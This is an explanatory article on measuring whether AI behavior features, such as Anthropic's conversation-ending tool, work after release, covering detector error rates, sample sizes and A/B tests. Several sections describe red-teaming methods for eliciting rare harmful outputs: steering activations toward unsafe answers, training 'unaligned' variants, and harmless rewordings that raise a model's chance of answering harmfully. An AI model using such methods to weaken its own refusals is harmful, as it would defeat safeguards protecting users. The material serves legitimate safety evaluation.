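# How AI labs could evaluate behavioral features after release without controlled baselines

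## What it means for a released behavior change to have worked

A behavioral feature is a deliberate change to how a released AI model acts in a defined kind of situation. A company can build one by training the model further, rewriting the instructions the model receives with each conversation, or adding a component to the product around it. One feature might point a person in crisis toward a helpline or alert a parent, and another might end an abusive conversation. The situation in which a feature should act is its trigger. Triggers tend to be rare. After release, the company has to find out whether the feature achieved its purpose.

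On August 15, 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced such a feature in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*. The feature lets two versions of its chatbot Claude end a conversation in the company's consumer chat apps if a user persists with harmful requests or abuse. Claude may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It must not do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send more messages in a closed chat, but can immediately start a new one, or edit and resend an earlier message to create a new branch of the old one.

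Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly as a precaution for the model's own sake. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and wanted measures that were easy to implement in place in case it does. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks, a pattern of "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations when testers let it do so in simulated chats. Anthropic called the feature "an ongoing experiment" and invited feedback from anyone surprised by how a conversation ended, but it did not describe a comparison group.

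More than a year later, Anthropic had still published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat, according to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (October 9, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check the assurance that the "vast majority" of users would never see it happen. Anthropic does publish other counts. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025.

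Ending conversations began as a form of relief for the model, but it now also enforces a rule on people. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) prohibited sustained and needless cruelty toward the company's models starting November 12. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) noted that ending the conversation is the primary means of enforcement, and the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. Relief and enforcement call for different measures of success.

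### Five questions

Judging whether a feature worked means answering five questions: whether the trigger occurred, whether the system recognized it, whether the model then acted as its designers intended, whether the action helped whoever it was for, and what problems the wrong activations caused. A good answer to one question is only weak evidence of a good answer to the next.

Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users in which something happens. Anthropic has published some figures related to the prevalence of abuse of Claude. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April, the company classified the emotional tone of Claude's replies on Claude.ai using Clio, its tool for extracting aggregate statistics from conversations while preserving privacy. The tone was negative in 1.7% of conversations, and 8.6% of those involved strong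 abusive language from the user, so about 15 in 10,000 conversations had both. A similar analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, gives about 11 in 10,000.

The trigger, abuse that continues through several redirections, could be rarer or more common than these figures suggest. Both counts start from Claude's tone, so they miss users who abuse Claude while it stays calm. They may also include abuse that wouldn't qualify, since much of what they count follows a failed task. *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News) reports that the rule that took effect in November exempts "common versions of user frustration", along with pushback, dark creative themes and model testing.

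A detector is an automated system that recognizes whether a trigger is present. Many features use a separate program for this, but here the detector is Claude itself, judging the conversation as it goes. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to provoke an ending, but the model kept chatting. An outside observer can't tell whether the attempt fell short of the bar of repeated failed redirection, Claude missed that the bar had been met, or Claude noticed and judged that one more try was worthwhile.

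Even if the trigger occurred and Claude recognized it, a grader, either a model or a person, must still judge whether ending the chat was the intended response. This is hard when the rules conflict. For example, an abusive user may also be suicidal, in which case Claude should stay. Anthropic has written, of its evaluations of suicide-related conversations, that users' intentions are often ambiguous and the appropriate response is not always clear-cut. One cluster in the published Opus 4.8 data combines users who make prohibited requests with users who disclose a serious crisis. Claude may eventually end chats with the first group, but it is instructed not to do so with people in the second group who are at imminent risk. A grader who knew only that a chat fell in this cluster could not judge whether ending it was right.

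Benefit is harder still to judge, because the intended beneficiary is the model. The available evidence comes from the models' own answers and is mixed. In interviews, Opus 4.8 expressed a wish to be able to end interactions with abusive users, as a minimal form of control and regardless of whether it feels distress. Mythos Preview consistently ranked the lack of such a tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, among its main concerns. But Anthropic also asked five models to choose between various improvements to their circumstances and giving a user minor help, such as saving someone a few hours. The ability to end interactions was the improvement they chose least often, at 23% of the time, compared with 88% for forming lasting relationships.

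Such answers depend heavily on wording. Across all the improvements offered, Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the improvement to minor helpfulness 47% of the time under neutral phrasing, 80% when the question mentioned Anthropic's welfare team, and 90% when the question also included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet validate what its models report about themselves. Even if Claude ended every abusive chat at the right moment, the company would not know whether this had prevented any distress. Features meant for people have a milder version of this problem. Whether a person in crisis called the helpline can be verified in principle, but the call happens after the chat ends, so the chat does not record it.

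A wrong activation ends a conversation that should have continued, such as one with a novelist or an angry programmer. Anthropic limited the damage by letting users branch off from closed chats. It also asked for complaints, which are useful but one-sided, because people may report an ending that surprised them, while hardly anyone will report that Claude should have ended their conversation and didn't.

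### The difference between two outcomes

Statisticians write the effect of a feature on one conversation or one person as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome of interest with the feature and Y(0) is the same outcome without it. Both are called potential outcomes, and only one of them ever happens. If Claude had the tool in a given chat, Y(0) is a counterfactual, the outcome the same conversation or person would have had without the tool. No amount of logging can recover it. A baseline is a measured comparison used in its place.

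The choice of Y can determine in advance whether the feature counts as a success. If Y is the number of abusive messages Claude receives in a chat after the third failed redirection, and Claude ends the chat at that point, then Y(1) is guaranteed to be zero because the chat accepts no more messages. If Y is instead the number of abusive messages the same user sends over the following week, including in new chats, the feature might reduce it, leave it unchanged, or raise it if the user comes back annoyed.

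A company can't observe the effect on any one user, but it can estimate the average effect over many. The standard way is to randomly assign each user to either the feature or the old behavior. The users who get the old behavior are the control group, and their average outcome serves as the baseline. This works because the assignment doesn't depend on how abusive, distressed or busy anyone is, so apart from the feature, the two groups differ only by chance.

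Without the coin, a comparison mixes two things together. Writing E for an average and a vertical bar for "among those with":

E[Y | feature] − E[Y | no feature] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | feature] + (E[Y(0) | feature] − E[Y(0) | no feature])

The left side is the observable difference between the two groups. The first term on the right is the effect of the feature on those who had it. The bracket is the difference there would have been between the groups if neither had the feature. When the bracket is not zero, there is confounding, which means that something other than the feature differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Random assignment makes the bracket zero, apart from chance differences.

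For example, Anthropic found in simulated conversations that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to amplify their own expressed distress turn after turn when a user kept criticizing them, and that later models did not. An analyst who compared Claude's expressed distress before August 2025 with its expressed distress in spring 2026 might well find a decline. The analyst could credit the conversation-ending tool, but the later models would have produced a decline even without it.

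Chance affects the results of even a perfect experiment, and a confidence interval expresses how much. In an invented example, 30 of 10,000 users with the feature send sustained abuse in a month, compared with 40 of 10,000 without it. The estimated effect is a drop of 0.10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.26 points to a rise of about 0.06. If the company repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a feature that does nothing. They are also compatible with one that prevents more than half of the abuse.

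### Catching and adding

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which depends heavily on prevalence. If 1,000 out of a million conversations contain the trigger, prevalence is 0.1%, close to the figures for abusive language above. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of the 1,000. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 conversations. Its precision is then 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

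A company can estimate precision by having graders read a sample of flagged conversations. Estimating sensitivity takes more work because the missed cases are scattered among all the unflagged conversations.

Even a detector with perfect scores on all of these would leave the effect unknown, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions in a month, and the model behind it would have refused 970 of them on its own. The filter changed the outcome for only 30 requests. For the other 970, Y(1) and Y(0) are the same. A dashboard that counts blocks will show 1,000, and that count can't be used to work out how many outcomes the filter changed.

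The rules for conversation ending create this problem. Unless the user asks it to, Claude may end a chat only after repeated attempts to redirect it have failed, so in most ended chats it will already have been refusing. The feature therefore adds protection against harmful content only where Claude would have given in on a later attempt. It could do more to relieve the model, by sparing it every abusive message the user would otherwise have sent, which might be fifty, or none if the user was about to give up. The log entry is the same in each case. A published count of ended chats would be welcome, but it would also include the ones that users asked Claude to end.

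### Why a baseline is usually missing

Labs most often lack a controlled baseline because they release a feature to everyone at once. With no users left on the old version, a lab has to compare against substitutes that differ in other ways. Claude Code had no conversation-ending tool in April 2026, but by November the EconoTimes article *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* listed it with Claude.ai as a place where Claude may end extreme conversations. For a time, only Claude.ai had the feature. But people use Claude Code to write software, so a difference in abuse between the two products would mostly reflect who was using them and for what.

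Companies also release several changes at once. Anthropic found sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in 25% of conversations where users sought relationship guidance. It wrote training data to reduce it in its next models, and the rate in Opus 4.7 was half that in Opus 4.6. Users got a less sycophantic model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new data, because the two models differed in other ways too. Sycophancy also fell in other domains. Anthropic took this as a sign that the training had generalized, which is plausible, but the same pattern would have appeared if the new model were less sycophantic for unrelated reasons.

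When a release bundles several behavior changes, a randomized experiment can isolate the effect of one only if it compares two versions that differ in that behavior alone. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. Claude's tone was positive in 57.7% of Opus 4.8 conversations on Claude.ai, compared with 55.7% for Opus 4.7. This comparison can measure the effect of switching to the new model as a whole, but not the effect of any one behavior change in it.

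When a feature is rarely triggered, any comparison is weak because even a test with many users may contain only a handful of relevant conversations. The Opus 4.8 analysis covered 40,000 Claude.ai conversations per model, and its cluster of insults and abusive language made up about 43 of them. A company that believes a feature helps people in danger will also hesitate to withhold it from a random group of them, even though that belief still needs testing.

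Privacy protections can also keep evaluators from seeing the relevant conversations. Clio, for example, does not report clusters below a minimum size. Anthropic noted that strong negative affect was rare enough in the Opus 4.8 tests to fall below that threshold on both Claude.ai and Claude Code. Clio would therefore have left out any conversations like those that prompted the company to build the feature, in which a user was abusive and the model appeared badly distressed.

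## How rare triggers limit what can be measured

Evaluating a rarely triggered feature can require anywhere from a few hundred thousand users to tens of millions, depending on which of the five questions a company is asking.

### What a clean record rules out

Under the fifth question, about wrong activations, a company might worry that its conversation-ending feature could close a chat on someone in immediate danger. Suppose graders check n conversations and find no such failure. If the feature fails in a share p of conversations, and conversations are independent, the chance of finding no failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

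A thousand conversations without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower rates. To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million conversations, the company needs about 30 million conversations without one. If it stopped at one million, a feature that fails once in ten million would pass about 90% of the time. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that feature would fail about ten times a day.

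The rule also assumes that the graders would have noticed a failure. If they catch only half of failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a much worse case, involving an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 rounds in a batch of test conversations, but a human review of the same rounds confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zero flags in 100 rounds puts the gate's flag rate below about 3%, but does not limit the defect rate. Applying the rule of three to the 23 missed defects shows that the gate probably catches no more than about 13% of defects.

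The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A language model that scored the conversations noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 rounds, but the gate didn't use those notes. The test conversations were machine-generated and weighted toward difficult orders, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to ordinary customers.

### How many users a comparison needs

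The rule of three bounds a single rate. To find out whether a feature changed a rate, a company has to compare two groups, and a standard formula gives the number of users it needs in each:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the rate of the bad outcome without the feature and p2 is the rate with it. The factor 7.85 follows from two conventions: a 5% chance of a false positive if the feature does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, known as the test's power.

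Take the third question, whether the model acts as its designers intended. Suppose 0.15% of weekly users meet the trigger, the share OpenAI has published for users whose chats show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and the feature cuts the share of these users who get a bad response from 10% to 5%. The formula gives about 430 triggered users per group, so the company has to assign about 290,000 users to each group. A large chatbot company can do that easily. But if the feature only cut the share from 10% to 9%, the test would need about 13,500 triggered users per group, and so about 9 million assigned users in each.

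The fourth question, whether the feature helped anyone, can be far harder to answer. Suppose a serious harm happens to one user in a million during the test, and the feature halves that rate. Detecting the difference takes about 47 million users per group, which would produce about 47 harms without the feature and 24 with it. For rare outcomes, the ability to detect an effect depends on the number of events. Detecting a halving takes about 47 events in the group without the feature, however many users that requires, and detecting a 10% reduction takes about 1,500.

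Including users who never triggered the feature can hide its effect. Suppose 5% of ordinary users cancel their subscription in a given month, and the feature lowers cancellations among triggered users from 10% to 5%. Across all users, the difference is 0.0075 percentage points, and the test would need about 130 million users per group to detect it. A company will therefore want to analyze only the triggered users, which requires running the same detector on both groups.

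### When most flags are wrong

A detector for a rare trigger produces so many false flags that its flag count is a poor guide to whether the trigger has become rarer. Suppose 0.05% of conversations contain the trigger, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Then only 31% of its flags are correct. The table shows how two different changes affect the flags per million conversations.

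| | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 | |
| True cases halve | 225 | 1,000 | 1,225 | −16% |
| Specificity rises to 99.95% | 450 | 500 | 950 | −34% |

If the trigger becomes half as common, flags fall by only 16%, because the number of false flags stays the same. If an engineer raises the detector's specificity by 0.05 percentage points, flags fall by 34%, even though user behavior hasn't changed. Someone who judged the feature by its flag count would think the second change was the bigger improvement. A flag count mixes together the first two questions, whether the trigger occurred and whether the system recognized it.

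Social media companies have dealt with this problem for years. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured share, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling model mainly to avoid false positives. When the measured share jumps, staff rerun the labeling on the same items and send those that most affect the result to experts before accepting the change as real.

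### Correcting for the detector's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Flags come from two places, the true cases that the detector catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

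In the example, the flag rate is 0.145%, so the estimate is 0.00045 / 0.899, or 0.05%, which is correct. The formula also gives the right answer after either change in the table, if someone has measured the detector's new specificity.

Measuring the detector's false-positive rate takes very many hand-labeled conversations when the trigger is rare. Suppose people label 1,000 conversations that don't contain the trigger. On average the detector will wrongly flag one, but it could easily flag none or two. If it flags none, the corrected prevalence comes out at 0.16%, three times the true value, and if it flags two, the result is −0.06%, which is impossible. To narrow the 95% confidence interval to roughly 0.03% to 0.07%, people would have to label about 120,000 conversations without the trigger.

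Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its classifier had a specificity of 96.8%, so the estimate became zero whenever the flag rate fell below 3.2%. That is tolerable for something common, but a classifier with the same error rates could hardly distinguish a prevalence of 0.05% from zero. The correction also doesn't help when a detector flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula then returns zero or less whatever the true prevalence, as it would have for the batch with 23 defects.

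Human annotators also miss defects. In the same study, two annotators independently labeled 80 rounds. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If the detector also tends to miss the defects that annotators overlook, its measured sensitivity will be higher than its true sensitivity.

The correction can also favor the wrong model when an evaluation compares two models, as evaluations of new features usually do, and applies the same grader error rates to both. The correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is a common measure of a grader's quality called Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Fiedler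 gives an example from a set of biology questions, where one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. With shared error rates, the correction produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes how Pinterest reuses a single labeled sample across many A/B tests because labeling each test separately would be impractical. These tests mostly change how the site ranks or filters content, so the labeler sees similar material in both groups. Reuse is riskier for a behavioral feature because the feature changes the text that the grader judges.

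### Spending labels where the cases are

A company that can afford only 1,000 human labels should sample flagged conversations at a higher rate than unflagged ones. In the detector example, 1,000 conversations chosen uniformly at random would contain 0.5 true cases on average. If people instead read 500 of the 1,450 flagged conversations and 500 of the 998,550 unflagged ones, they would find about 155 true cases among the flagged conversations and could estimate the number of correct flags to within about 10%.

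To estimate the total for the whole population, the analyst weights each sampled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged conversation counts as about three conversations, and an unflagged one as about 2,000. In this stratified sample, the weights prevent the oversampling of flagged conversations from inflating the estimate. But a single case found among the unflagged conversations would add about 2,000 to the estimated total.

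Pinterest uses a smoother version of this, in which an item's chance of being selected for labeling rises with its views and with a risk score from the site's safety models. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, because otherwise the estimate would miss violations that the safety models had scored as harmless. An LLM then labels the selected items. Dobi and colleagues report that LLM labeling cut costs more than tenfold compared with human review alone, with decisions of comparable quality. They also warn that sampling risky items too heavily makes the weights so uneven that the estimate becomes less precise.

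A company can also combine a few human labels with many machine labels. In a method called PPI++, a refinement of what statisticians call prediction-powered inference, the estimate starts from the rate that people found in their own sample. It then adjusts that rate by how much the machine's flag rate differs between the whole population and the sample:

estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate overall − machine rate in the sample)

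Suppose people find the trigger in 1.0% of their sample, while a machine grader flags 1.5% of that sample and 1.8% of all conversations. The sample evidently contained slightly too few cases, so PPI++ multiplies the 0.3-point difference by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the human estimate. With λ at 0.5, the estimate rises to 1.15%. The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor grader has little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true value close to 95% of the time even with weak graders, while intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates often missed it. But PPI++ requires new human labels for each model. It also doesn't add cases to the human sample, so at a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample would have to be very large to contain more than a handful.

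### Why missed cases stay missing

The sample of 500 unflagged conversations in the example would almost certainly contain no true cases, since there are only 50 among all 998,550 unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 is compatible with as many as 6,000 missed cases overall, so the detector's sensitivity could be anywhere from 7% to nearly 100%. People would have to read about 200,000 unflagged conversations to find even ten missed cases.

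In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran into this limit with a detector for eight kinds of chatbot behavior that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. A lightweight classifier first picks out candidate responses, with a threshold meant to keep at least 90% of the true cases. A language model then checks only those candidates, and the detector flags a response only if both stages flag it.

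On human-labeled test data, the best cascade had an average precision of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.76 across the eight behaviors. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, it needed 97.1% fewer calls to the language model than judging everything directly. That saving makes it practical to monitor a service where the behaviors are rare.

But the sensitivity figure applies only to the test data. The team wrote prompts to provoke the behaviors and chose which responses to label so that there would be enough positive examples. On the outside datasets, people checked only responses that a detector had flagged, so Akpinar and colleagues say they cannot estimate sensitivity or prevalence there.

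Their results suggest this gap matters. The cascade's precision was 97% on a small public set of conversations involving delusions, but about 76% on excerpts from the companion app Replika. When the language model alone judged every Replika response, it flagged more than a quarter for claiming a physical body. Many of these contained stage directions from role-play, which the team had excluded from its training data. A detector's sensitivity could shift just as much between kinds of conversation without anyone noticing. In a sample of about 10,000 WildChat responses, the share with at least one flag ranged from 0.4% to 3.8% depending on the detector, and we can't tell from the available labels which figure is closest to the truth.

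A company would probably have the same problem internally. To protect users' privacy, the Microsoft team suggests validating detectors on synthetic and outside data rather than having staff routinely read real conversations. A company that did this would not be measuring the detectors' sensitivity on its own traffic.

The same study shows why counting responses can exaggerate the evidence. In 705 conversations from a dataset on delusions, a chatbot that had just shown one of the behaviors was about four to seven times as likely as usual to show it again in its next response. The 6,237 responses in those conversations therefore hold less information than 6,237 responses from separate conversations would. If an analyst treated each response as independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound that is too low, and the sample-size formula would give a sample that is too small.

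### Sampling the model's rare failures

A company can't get more messages from users in crisis, but it can have the model answer the same message as many times as it likes, which helps with the third question. A model that answers a message safely once may not do so every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

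Drawing 10,000 answers to every message is expensive. Importance sampling is cheaper because it draws from an altered model that fails more often, and then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the released model writes response x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then

failure probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over responses from the altered model.

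Angell and colleagues added a vector to their models' internal activations to push the models toward unsafe answers. They then corrected for the change by giving less weight to harmful responses that it had made likelier, so a response that became a thousand times likelier counted as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the company has but most outside evaluators don't. It also relies on an automated judge of harm, and such judges make errors.

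Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of much rarer events by training the altered model, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. After training, each estimate needed only 128 samples, and for a typical event 95% of the estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. Even a rough estimate is useful when the alternative is not observing the event at all. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the efficiency figure comes from simple events such as the appearance of a particular token (a word or piece of a word).

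The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PosteriorBench* by generating a billion responses from a small model, enough to collect genuine examples of behaviors as rare as one in 100,000. They then compared these examples with the output of altered models on 21 tasks. Adding instructions or activation vectors required few resources, but the results stopped improving while still far from the real examples. On a profanity task, a model altered with a vector produced mostly gibberish. The original model would almost never write those responses, so they get almost no weight in the probability estimate, and realistic failures seldom appear in the sample. Training on genuine examples worked better but required finding them first. The altered models that came closer to the real failures also gave more accurate probability estimates.

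The most relevant test for a crisis feature was also one of the hardest. In response to one prompt, the small model directly encouraged the user to commit suicide about twice in 10,000 responses. Even explicitly instructing the model to do this never raised the rate to the 10% that the benchmark required. Angell and colleagues may have succeeded partly because they mostly studied failures in which a model complies with a request it normally refuses, and researchers already have a good method for weakening refusals.

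### From one message to many

Each of these estimates applies to one exact message, and small changes in wording can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless rewordings of each request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than one chance in a million of answering harmfully when asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes". The probability was 19% for the worst rewording, which asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread". A company that tested only the first version would have concluded that the model was safe.

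Testing many messages helps, but users will send many more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous messages in a test set to the worst ones likely to turn up after release. They estimate the probability p that each message produces the bad behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that these points will lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect in a much larger set of messages.

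When they used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across their misuse tests, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model it should have fixed.

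The method fits its line to only ten messages, so a few unusual ones can tilt it. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same advice. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to include those. The tests never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, but going from a thousand test messages to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million. The most important limit is that the forecast depends on future messages resembling the test messages.

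That assumption matters a great deal, judging by a method that varies the messages instead of the responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models write responses of 20,000 tokens or more. They sent a model 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% that produced the longest responses, generated variations on those, and repeated the process until they reached the target length. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by a tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they reached a probability of about one in 3,000 with 3,700 queries, without access to the model's internals.

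Eshra and colleagues constructed their prompts using the geometry of a separate small model, and swapping that model for another changed their estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. A company needs the messages its users actually send to estimate that, and OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations can't measure behaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

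## Randomized tests on live users

An A/B test gives a company the control group that most releases lack. Both versions run over the same weeks, so a news event or another product change affects both groups alike and can't explain a difference between them. The test is easiest to run when the feature is an instruction or a product component that engineers can switch on for only some accounts. If the feature comes from training, the company has to serve two models at once.

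### Users or conversations

A company could also randomize by conversation, which would give it more units to compare, but one conversation can affect the next and bias the results. Suppose Claude ends an abusive chat, and the annoyed user opens a new one in which the feature happens to be off. The abuse in the new chat counts against the control group, although the feature provoked it, so the feature looks better than it is. This is called displacement: unwanted use moves to another conversation, account, wording or product instead of stopping. If the company randomizes by user, both chats fall in the same group unless the user switches accounts.

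The number of units a company randomizes also limits how much it can learn. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and shows a red pop-up when it finds a serious problem. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits but only 106 clinicians, so a few unusually careful clinicians in one group could affect thousands of visits. The researchers repeated the analysis with a model that accounts for visits sharing a clinician, and the results for diagnosis and treatment barely changed.

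Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The benefit to patients is less clear. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients for this follow-up.

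### Logging the trigger in both groups

The company can identify triggered users by running the same detector in both groups but letting the feature act in only one. Penda did this with a "shadow mode", in which the software analyzed each visit and logged its alerts for clinicians without the tool, but didn't display them. The analyst can then compare triggered users who got the feature with triggered users who would have got it. Multiplying the difference by the share of users who trigger gives the average effect across all users. At a trigger rate of 5%, this method cuts the variance of that estimate about 20-fold compared with averaging over all users, according to *Zero to Hero* (2021) by Deng, Kanai and colleagues at Airbnb.

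How much a company saves depends on the outcome. The table continues the earlier example, in which 0.15% of users meet the trigger and the feature cuts the rate of a bad outcome among them from 10% to 5%.

| Outcome | Users per group if everyone counts | Users per group if only triggered users count |
|---|---|---|
| Bad response to a crisis message | 310,000 | 290,000 |
| Canceled subscription (5% among other users) | 130 million | 290,000 |

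Analyzing only triggered users greatly reduces the number of users needed to measure cancellations, but barely reduces the number needed to measure bad responses to crisis messages. Someone who never sends a crisis message can't get a bad response to one, so untriggered users add almost no noise to that measure. Restricting the analysis still greatly reduces the grading, because graders check the conversations of about 430 users per group instead of 310,000.

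The detector's false flags also enter the comparison. Graders can remove them by reading each flagged conversation only up to the point where the feature would act. The text after that point differs between the groups, so a grader who saw it might apply a different standard to each group.

### When the feature changes who triggers

Comparing triggered cases is fair only if the feature doesn't influence who triggers. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) formally assumes that whether a user triggers doesn't depend on that user's assignment or anyone else's, and it restricts an analysis to triggered users only after testing for violations. A simple test is to compare the number of triggered users in each group, which should be about the same if the groups are the same size. But similar counts don't prove that the same kinds of users triggered in both groups.

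At Penda, the assumption failed. Among clinicians who saw alerts, the share of visits whose first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who didn't see them. The clinicians who saw alerts had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool could point them out. Looking only at visits with a red alert would leave out those avoided mistakes, which are part of the benefit, and would compare two different mixes of visits. Korom and colleagues' main analysis covers all visits, which avoids this problem. They also report a 31.5% reduction in diagnostic errors among visits with a red alert, which is harder to interpret.

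A chatbot feature could have a similar effect. If teenagers learn that certain messages alert a parent, some will stop sending them. The users in the feature group who still trigger alerts would then be the ones who didn't know about them or didn't mind.

One solution is to randomly assign users to groups when they first trigger the feature, before it can affect them. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes how Twitter did this in 2021 with a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. An algorithm checked everyone's draft replies. The first time it flagged a user's reply, Twitter randomly assigned that user to a group that saw prompts or a group that didn't, and the user stayed there for the rest of the six-week experiment. The two groups had 109,501 and 109,551 users. The prompted users wrote 6% fewer flagged replies after that,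 so the groups would have been unbalanced if Twitter had compared flagged replies instead of users.

Once a user first meets the condition that triggers a feature, the analysis should count everything the user does afterward, including on days without a trigger. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends this because a feature may also affect sessions in which it doesn't act. In Twitter's experiment with prompts about offensive replies, prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. They edited or withdrew 31% of the replies that drew a prompt, so a dashboard of those reactions would have suggested a far larger effect. Even the 6.4% may be a slight overestimate, because Katsaros and colleagues used the same algorithm to trigger prompts and to count offensive replies. An insult reworded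 just enough to escape the algorithm therefore counted as an improvement.

A test that randomly assigns users to groups when they first trigger a feature can't detect deterrence, because people whom the feature discourages from ever triggering it never enter the test. For a feature like a parental alert, the company would also need to compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't.

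### Early looks and late ones

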